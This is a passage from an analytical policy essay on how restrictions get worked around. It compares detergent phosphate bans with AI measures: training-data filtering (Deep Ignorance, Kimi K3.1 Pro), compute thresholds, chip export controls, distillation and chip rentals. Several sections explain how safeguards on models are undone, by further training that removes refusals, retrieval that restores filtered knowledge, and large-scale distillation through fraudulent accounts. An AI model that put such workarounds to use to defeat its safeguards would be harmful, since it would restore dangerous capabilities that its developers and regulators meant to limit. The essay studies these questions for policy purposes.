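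The bans use the face as a proxy, and how well it works depends on what a city wanted to prevent. If the aim was to stop arrests based on misread faces, the definition fits closely and rightly leaves out Track. But the definition is too narrow if the aim was to stop the police from following people around the city. The EU's exemption for polymers has a similar flaw, since it uses large molecular size as a proxy for harmlessness. San Francisco's findings refer to civil liberties and to surveillance technology in general, which suggests that the supervisors had the broader aim.

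An imperfect proxy can still be the right choice. The article cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's example of a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit, which catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones but is far easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely. A ban on facial recognition is likewise easier to follow and enforce than a ban on "tracking", which would raise awkward questions about whether it covered an officer watching a single recording by hand or a search for a missing child. The article recommends using fewer proxies, stating a rule's purpose in its text and reviewing the rule often as technology changes.

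Another option is to regulate the tracking itself. In November 2026 an independent audit recommended that Seattle's police obtain a warrant before tracking people with their Real Time Crime Center, which combines camera feeds and other data (*Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools*, 2026). Depending on its wording, a rule like that could apply equally to tracking by face, coat or license plate.

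## Removing hazardous material from training data

Data filtering means leaving some material out of the data a model learns from. It takes place earlier than city bans on facial recognition, which restrict a finished tool. A model that has never read about a dangerous subject should know less about it and be less useful to someone who wants to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists three problems: filtering a very large dataset is expensive, filters make mistakes, and removing material can make the dataset worse.

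Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for dangerous requests and block some of them, but it can't do this once people have their own copies. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the parameters can train the model further and undo the refusals. They gain much less by doing so if the model never learned the subject.

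### Models that never learned the biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to know little about the kinds of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filtering had two stages. A program first searched each document for a list of warning terms such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labeled, then classified each of the others as one to keep or remove. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

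A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the main training documents. In the smaller, more specialized set used at the end of training, the list caught 9.4% of documents, but filtering with the second stage removed only 5.0% of the set. The small model therefore classified as harmless almost half of the documents the strict filter removed from that set.

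The standard test of hazardous knowledge uses multiple-choice questions with four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge, reading and common sense showed no clear decline.

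The filtered models' ignorance was also durable. The researchers trained these models further on the kind of biology text that had been removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid those methods but did not affect the filtered models' ignorance.

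O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that the protection is permanent. Someone who can do a little further training can usually do more, so the researchers expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. The dataset and tests they borrowed, which are a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous material, cost more than $200,000 to make.

### What the models could still look up

The filtered models did much better when the prompt included the relevant information. The researchers had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models could answer well. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read and use them. Connecting a filtered model to a search engine could therefore restore much of what the filter removed, and testing the model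 alone would not reveal this.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a paper can also read it, so the model may not add much. This is more reassuring for a small model than for a current one, which can search through many papers and explain how they fit together. This ability can also be useful, because a company that hosts its own model could let vetted scientists connect it to a database of sensitive biology and keep everyone else out.

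Another safeguard, applied after training, disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics. It did stop models from using the abstracts, and it worked well with filtering. But no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the researchers tried.

Filtering also seems to work better on some things than on others. Researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering removes knowledge more effectively than tendencies. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, so removing them removes the fact, whereas a model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without specialized knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't settle how well filtering would work on a skill such as hacking, which takes some specialized knowledge and a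 lot of general programming ability.

### Results from 2026

Later experiments mostly support filtering, at least for knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities. They hid individual tokens from the learning process instead of dropping whole documents.

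They worked at this scale because models can learn from scraps of text. The developers of GPT-2, an early language model, trained it on English documents, but it learned some basic French from short quotations in a few of them. A filter that removes whole documents has to discard a lot of harmless text to catch every scrap.

The largest model trained with hidden tokens was only as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For filtering by document, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions and lost no noticeable ability in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models got larger. This is evidence against the idea that a larger model will work out what is missing, although the largest model tested was far smaller than current models.

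Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and made the model worse at medicine during training by running the learning step in reverse on medical text at intervals. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have needed after filtering alone.

Protein language models, which learn from proteins' amino acid sequences instead of ordinary text, are the exception. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that relatively little further training could reverse the effects of filtering in these models. All proteins follow the same chemistry, so a model trained on the permitted ones may already have learned most of what it needs to model the excluded ones. Whether or not that is the reason, results for medical text can't be assumed to hold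 for other kinds of data. The researchers withheld their models, data and training code for safety and called for other safeguards, such as controls on who can get the data.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with almost 3 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot removed hacking-related material before the release but kept general programming tasks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company did not want to release open weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

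Moonshot also tested the released model against a version trained without the cuts and published the results, which developers rarely do. In the test, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a model receives a program, its source code and a short hint, and has to exploit a recently disclosed flaw. Each version had three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds scores for the previous model, Kimi K3, and for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

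| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the share of tasks it failed. The released model is still far better at hacking than K3. Its score is 47.7 percentage points higher than K3's, about five-sixths of the 57.2-point increase there would have been without the cuts.

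General programming skill could account for those 47.7 points, and some of the evidence supports this. Moonshot found that hacking ability rose steadily as it trained the model more, and traced the rise to security material in the general data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both, and most of the improvement remained. The test also gives the model the source code to read, much as O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the abstracts. A strong programmer who has never studied hacking can still find a mistake in code and work out what an attacker could do with it.

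But the comparison doesn't rule out two other explanations. The filter may have missed some of the hacking material. K3 may also have learned a good deal about security in its original training, and the extra training may have taught the new model to use it. The announcement on Kimi, Moonshot's website for its models, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. Moonshot therefore filtered late, after the model had already been trained on a vast amount of text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Rathi and Radford argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

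Which explanation is right matters for policy. If general skill accounts for most of the improvement, a better filter would not achieve much more. If more of it came from material that the filter missed or that K3 had already learned, filtering from the start could make a much larger difference. Finding out would require training a model of this size from scratch without the hacking material, which is very expensive. Anyone can test the released model, but only Moonshot has the unfiltered version to compare it with.

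British and American government institutes tested K3, the starting point, in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). These scores can't be compared directly with Moonshot's, which came from a different test, but they confirm that K3 was well behind the leaders.

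On Moonshot's own test, the cuts kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have beaten. This met the company's stated aim. But someone who wants help with hacking could switch to DeepSeek's slightly better open model, which would be an ordinary substitution. The cuts also hinder defenders, because people who maintain old software need to find the same flaws to fix them.

China's government has proposed restricting AI technology based on its function instead. Baptista reports that draft export controls, published the same month, would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. Such rules would apply regardless of what a tool's developer left out of the training data.

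### When the older model is still there

Users can also get around a filter by declining to upgrade, as an early image generator shows. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open model that turns written descriptions into pictures. The company had filtered sexual images out of the training data, but the filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the new model drew people badly. Two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a looser filter.

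Many users stayed with version 1.5, which they already had, and kept making and sharing modified versions of it, including some for producing sexual images. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the filter, because version 2.0 also used a different component to interpret descriptions. Wording that had worked before, such as an artist's name, often stopped working, so even users who never wanted sexual images had good reasons not to switch.

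A household could stock up on phosphate detergent before a ban, but it would eventually run out. People who download an AI model can keep using it indefinitely and copy it for others. Filtering the training data of a new open model therefore doesn't remove the capabilities of an older one, though the older model may matter less as it falls behind. Developers still filter their training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information before training.

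### Functions that return on their own

When governments limited phosphates, someone had to choose each replacement, and even a liquid detergent with no builder followed a chosen recipe. Procter & Gamble bought NTA by the ton and added it to its powder, and Canadian scientists could then look for it in tap water. The consultants who studied the Danish market could ask manufacturers what they would use instead.

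A filtered model can regain what the filter removed without anyone deciding to replace it. When a developer improves a model's programming, its hacking improves too. A business that connects the model to a search engine to answer questions about current events also gives it access to the papers that were filtered out. A laboratory that trains an open model further on scientific literature for its own research may restore some of the missing knowledge. Because none of them set out to undo the filtering, they have no reason to report the change or study its risk.

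Asking whether the replacement is worse than the original makes less sense for filtered training data than it did for detergents, because the capability that comes back is all or part of the original one. The new danger is that people may rely on the filter after it has stopped working. They might, for example, drop other safeguards because they believe the model knows nothing about the subject.

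How much comes back probably depends on what the developer removed. The experiments on biology and medicine suggest that obscure facts can stay missing through a lot of further training, as long as nobody supplies them. Hacking appears to be mostly general ability applied to a particular purpose, and skills like that are likely to return sooner.

An unchanged filter can also become less effective over time. The European limit on phosphorus per wash allows the same amount in a new detergent as in an old one. But if a developer removes the same hacking material from each new model's training data, each model may be better than the last at hacking without it. The government test of K3 and the release of K3.1 Pro were only about three months apart.

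## Limits on training compute and advanced chips

Governments have tried to limit, or at least track, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. Training compute is also convenient for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) accepts that compute is easy to measure but argues that it is often a poor proxy for harm, because harm depends on what people use a model for.

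### Duties that begin at a threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. It can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model just as capable.

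California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's law on frontier AI, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

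Neither law forbids a large training run, so developers don't need a substitute as detergent makers did. But a dangerous capability may become possible with less computing, in a model that the laws' duties don't cover. California's legislators expected this, and their findings mention that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

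### Controls on the chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted an input to AI training by requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. At first, whether a chip needed a license depended on how fast it computed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with the same computing speed but slower links, which it could sell in China without a license. In October 2023 the government stopped considering link speed, so the H800 needed a license too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the 2023 rules as closing loopholes.

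The Commerce Department then loosened and tightened the policy within one year. In January 2026 it stopped presuming it would refuse licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips and began reviewing applications case by case, under conditions set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May the bureau reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that companies headquartered in China need a license even for their offices abroad. In November it restricted chip rentals as well.

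Developers can reduce both the operations and the chips they need by training more efficiently or on another model's answers. They can avoid the export controls by renting chips abroad or buying Chinese ones, but the European and Californian thresholds still apply because they count operations on any chip in any country. Developers can avoid those thresholds by doing more computing when people use a model, but they still need chips, which the export controls restrict.

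### Training with fewer operations

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that matched or beat much more expensive ones on many tests. A month later it released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason through problems. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the company's article on R1 in *Nature* (2025) give the computing used in chip-hours (one H800 chip running for one hour) and price each chip-hour at an assumed rent of $2.

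| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, training to reason | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $5.6 million total for V3, widely cited as the price of a leading model, covers only the final training run. The V3 report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the design and data. It also treats the 2,048 chips as rented, although DeepSeek first needed access to a cluster. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation and had spent well over $1 billion on servers. The $294,000 figure for R1 likewise excludes the cost of V3, the model from which R1 was trained.

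Even so, the final run was efficient. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because it sends each one to a few specialized parts of the model. It also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but quicker to process. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

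6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released five months earlier, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, more than eleven times as much.

A compute threshold becomes less informative as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slower rate, or in seven months at the faster one. A regulator might have an accurate record of every run above the threshold but no longer know which capabilities exist below it. More efficient training methods are also harder to track than chips, because they are ideas that a company can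 keep secret or publish. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of more advanced AI. The estimates also vary too widely to base a schedule on.

Scale still matters despite gains in efficiency. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than four times as many parameters as V3. Parameter count is only a loose guide to training compute, but a developer that could get everything it wanted from efficiency would have little reason to build and run such a large model. K3.1 Pro's predecessor, K3, was also well behind the top American models at hacking.

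### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer avoids much of the computing that the teacher's developer used to find out how to produce good answers.

In DeepSeek's first paper on R1, a smaller model did much better after learning from a stronger model's examples than after extensive practice. DeepSeek used two copies of a model with 32 billion parameters, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It trained one copy on problems for more than 10,000 steps, with a reward for correct answers. That copy then solved 47.0% of the problems on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. DeepSeek trained the other copy on about 800,000 examples it had prepared, mostly with R1, and that copy solved 72.6%.

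American companies have reported that others did the same thing to their models without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it in January 2025. DeepSeek has since replied that R1 did not learn from examples of reasoning by OpenAI's models, but that V3's training data came from the web and could include text those models had written. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

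The last two totals are well above the 800,000 examples that made such a difference to Alibaba's model, so distillation on this scale could plausibly matter. But Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and only Anthropic has the account records. We also can't tell from the numbers how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

A regulator checking the student's training records would find a small run and nothing about the teacher. Counting the computing used to generate the examples would hardly help. If each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples was 5,000 tokens long, generating them took about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thirty-thousandth of the European threshold. Training the teacher took far more computing, and another company may have done that. The owner of a teacher that runs on its own servers can at least look for suspicious accounts. Nobody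 can do this for R1, which anyone can download and whose license expressly permits distillation.

### More computing at the time of use

A model can also do better if it works on each question for longer. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Users can also ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. On AIME 2024, R1-Zero solved 71.0% of the problems with one attempt at each and 86.7% with a vote among 64 attempts. Both scores came from the same model with the same training compute, but the second took 64 times as much computing to produce.

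A model's capability depends on how much computing is used to run it, so a regulator cannot assign it a single level. A test that allows one attempt per question understates what a user with a large budget can do, and the extra computing happens after release, spread over many customers and machines. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of only a few can run it. Authorities can find a large training site from its electricity use, but there are far too many small clusters to track.

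Voting helps most when a question has a definite answer, and making 64 attempts at every question would be expensive for a company with millions of users. Very heavy use may therefore still need the large data centers that governments can watch.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent remote access to chips that it was not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysian data centers became a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarized in Parekh's *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (2026). Police under facial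 recognition bans had used a similar workaround, asking officers elsewhere to run their searches.

Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays an account from three unnamed sources of Chinese companies asking foreign data centers to reserve capacity for them before the rule changed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that data centers already providing such computing have 90 days to get a license. Most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore,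 Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, unless the chips are for American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 or H800 manages about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 15,832 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 chips. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 would have been 2.7 times over it. But 758 chips could get through V3's 2,788,000 chip-hours in

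2,788,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,680 hours,

or about five months. The threshold does more to slow down a run like V3's than to prevent it.

The bureau anticipated one way around the limit. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers networked to work as a unified whole count as one. It is less clear how the rule applies to a customer who rents from several unrelated operators and combines the results. Barnett expects training across scattered sites to become a serious problem for regulators as the methods improve.

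When a company rents chips, export records show where the chips are, but only the operator knows who is using them and for what, and a customer may hide its owners behind a subsidiary. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so officials must also determine whether a cluster is ranking videos or training a model. Still, rented chips are easier to supervise than chips that have disappeared. Barnett wants governments to encourage cloud access instead of direct sales to small buyers because it keeps the hardware in a few large sites.

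Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate for SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The estimate rests partly on private data and leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent. Part of their public evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. That ratio is weak evidence on its own, because China counts goods by where they were made, Taiwan counts them by where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence, since shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs.

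### Chinese-made chips

China can also replace the restricted chips with its own. The best known are Huawei's Ascend processors, which are slower than Nvidia's best, so Huawei connects more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 chips could do about 300 quadrillion operations per second, compared with 180 quadrillion for a 72-chip Nvidia system. Each Huawei chip was about a third as fast as an Nvidia chip, and the whole system used roughly four times as much power. China has plenty of electricity, so using more power to make up for slower chips is a reasonable trade.

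Training models on Huawei's Ascend chips has been harder than running finished models on them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. But training on Huawei hardware is possible for some models, and in January 2026 another Chinese developer, Zhipu, announced an image-generating model trained entirely on it.

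When a Huawei chip replaces an Nvidia chip, American officials lose a sales record and a license application, and have to estimate Chinese production from the outside. In June 2025, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Such estimates can miss chips made elsewhere. In 2024, parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for a different customer were found in Huawei's processors. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, but it doesn't help officials see what Chinese factories produce.

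### Whether the controls produced the efficiency

Many people took V3 as proof that the chip controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to work more efficiently. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money. The controls also affected V3's design. The H800 had slow links between chips because of the 2022 rules, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic over those links. A developer with ordinary H100s would have had less reason to do this.

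The other savings are hard to attribute to the controls. Google researchers were using models made of specialized parts years before 2022, and 8-bit arithmetic saves money on any chip that supports it. The slowest estimate Barnett cites, a threefold gain each year, is also based mostly on data from before the controls. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend. Amodei supports the controls and had an interest in making that argument.

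Llama was a poor measure of the most efficient model that an American company could have trained, because Meta had deliberately chosen a simple design that uses every parameter for every token. The comparison with Llama is therefore weak evidence against Amodei, even though the estimates in Barnett's range predict a gain of only 1.6 to 5.5 times over five months, not eleven.

Comparing developers over the same period would give better evidence. If the controls cause efficiency gains, companies short of chips should have improved faster since 2022 than equally skilled companies with plenty. Dated research records could also show whether DeepSeek started work on a method before or after it expected a shortage. American developers would have little use for a workaround for slow links, but if they adopt a method as soon as they learn of it, they would probably have found it themselves before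 long. The policy changes of 2026 offer another rough test. Efficiency work at Chinese companies should have slowed if H200s became easier to get and should speed up now that renting is harder, although new chips and new ideas arriving at the same time will make the result harder to interpret.

On present evidence, the controls probably prompted the work on slow links and perhaps some of the urgency, but most of the saving would have come anyway. The same uncertainty applied to Track, software that follows people without using their faces, because its roots were older than the bans. Even if the controls did make training more efficient, that would not prove they had failed. A company that learns to train a model with a third of the chips could use the same method to train a better one with all of them.

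### Counting later training

A law can respond to substitution by counting the substitutes toward its limit. For example, the computing total in SB 53 "shall include" the computing for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (practice with rewards, as in R1's training) or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model.

Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold, and keeps improving it.

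| Training | Operations | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| More training for the next version | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ |

No single stage comes near 10²⁶, but the next version is a frontier model under the law. Without the counting rule, a company could stay below the threshold indefinitely by splitting its training into stages. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, which shows that developers do build new models this way, whatever their reasons. The AI Act's preamble similarly counts fine-tuning before release and the computing used to generate training data.

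The result changes if one company releases the model at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and another downloads it and does the last stage. The total is still 1.05 × 10²⁶, so the new model seems to meet the definition. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing to reach the threshold. The first company used slightly less than that and the second used a tenth of it, so on a plain reading, neither has the law's duties.

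The rule also does nothing about later training that is effective but uses little compute. R1's reasoning training added about 5% to V3's chip-hours, which leaves the total at around a third of the European threshold. SB 53 doesn't count a teacher model's training or the computing that customers use. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the broader concept of "post-training modification". According to a California State Assembly analysis, this included giving a model access to tools or data and removing its safeguards. That definition is closer to how capabilities grow in practice, but the changes it covers are much harder to add up than training compute.

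SB 53 leaves further widening to the legislature. An early version let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly analysis of September 2025. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds between reviews.

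## How far the detergent history predicts substitution in AI

The table below compares the detergent cases with the AI ones. It adds Italy, which blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. Some Italians seem to have got around the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

| Restricted | Demand that remained | Substitute | In use before the rule? | Who examined it | What they found | Could the switch be undone? |
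|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphate, United States | Clean laundry in hard water | NTA, then sodium carbonate | Yes | Government scientists, mostly after NTA was on sale | Later tests contradicted the first alarm about NTA; carbonate was better for lakes but more caustic | Yes; makers dropped NTA in December 1970 |
| Phosphate, Canada | The same | NTA | Yes | The government and Procter & Gamble | Average level in tap water under 1% of the later limit | Yes; bacteria break NTA down |
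| Phosphate, Europe | The same | Zeolites with polycarboxylates | Yes | Mostly industry | Low risk in rivers; slow build-up in soil | Sales could stop, but residues would last for years |
| Facial recognition by city agencies | Finding and following suspects | Track; searches by other police forces | Partly | Nobody has published tests of Track | Accuracy unknown | Yes |
| Hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data | Strong programming | General programming skill, probably | Yes | Moonshot | Five-sixths of the improvement in hacking remained | No; anyone can keep the weights |
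| Advanced chips and large training runs | Capable models | Efficient training, distillation, rented and Chinese chips | Mostly | Analysts, rival companies and officials | Strong models below the legal thresholds | Rentals yes; published methods and weights no |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Help with code and writing | VPNs | Yes | Economists | Modest effect on programmers, of disputed size | Yes |

The detergent history strongly supports the claim that a substitute will appear, partly supports the claim that it will be unexamined, and gives little support to the claim that it will be worse.

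### Substitutes that already existed

Most of the substitutes in the table, including NTA and some of DeepSeek's training methods, were in use before the restriction. Track is a partial exception, because its technology predates the bans but the product does not. A regulator who restricts an AI component should therefore expect people to turn first to something they already have.

Substitution is often incomplete, though. Filtering made Moonshot's model somewhat worse at hacking, and it kept the filtered knowledge out of the smaller biology models unless someone supplied the papers. Chemical rules can also have large but partial effects. The European Chemicals Agency's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process* estimates that Swedish firms cut their annual use of substances that need special permission by about 40% within five years of listing.

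Measurements of people's exposure show the same kind of switch. *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data to Bisphenols, Phthalates, DINCH* compares samples from Europeans over about two decades. In women, levels of the plastics ingredient BPA fell and levels of its substitutes BPS and BPF rose at around the time the EU restricted BPA. The researchers did not test whether the restrictions caused the change.

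These cases can't show that a substitute always appears, because people tend to hear about a restriction when someone gets around it. If a police department gave up facial recognition and simply identified fewer suspects, few reporters would write about it.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's ban is the only one of these AI cases that researchers have studied with a comparison group. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, saying that its maker, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

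Economists studied the effect on programmers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in Italians' activity with the change in nearby countries over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all the countries equally. This method assumes that Italian activity would otherwise have changed by the same amount as activity in those countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. This figure refers to the chance that a programmer would publish a finished version of some software on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The fall occurred only among programmers who listed an employer or other organization, and broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

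A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper with a larger study and found no significant overall fall in output. Italians did resolve fewer issues (bug reports and requests for changes). Programmers with newer accounts became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down with its mistakes or distracting them.

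Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed programmers for 16 weeks and found a fall in output, especially among beginners.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | About 8,200 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period studied after the ban began | Five working days | Four working days | Eight weeks, four of them after the ban ended |
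| Overall output during the ban | No significant change, except in software releases | No significant change, except in resolved issues | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced programmers | Not separated by experience alone | More output | Down 15.2% |

The studies define experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group covers accounts created in 2017 or later, about half the total, while Bonabi and colleagues' beginners are the quarter with the newest accounts. One study also measures whether a programmer did anything on a given day, and the other measures how much. The longer period can't be the whole explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues found an overall fall of 8.7% in the first week alone. The ban probably reduced output somewhat, but its effect on beginners remains unclear.

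The recovery is also less clear-cut than the 2023 paper suggested. In Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates, output was close to normal in the second and third weeks of the ban, then about 7% lower in the fourth, although the evidence for the drop is weak. If everyone had quickly found a lasting way around the ban, output should have stayed near normal.

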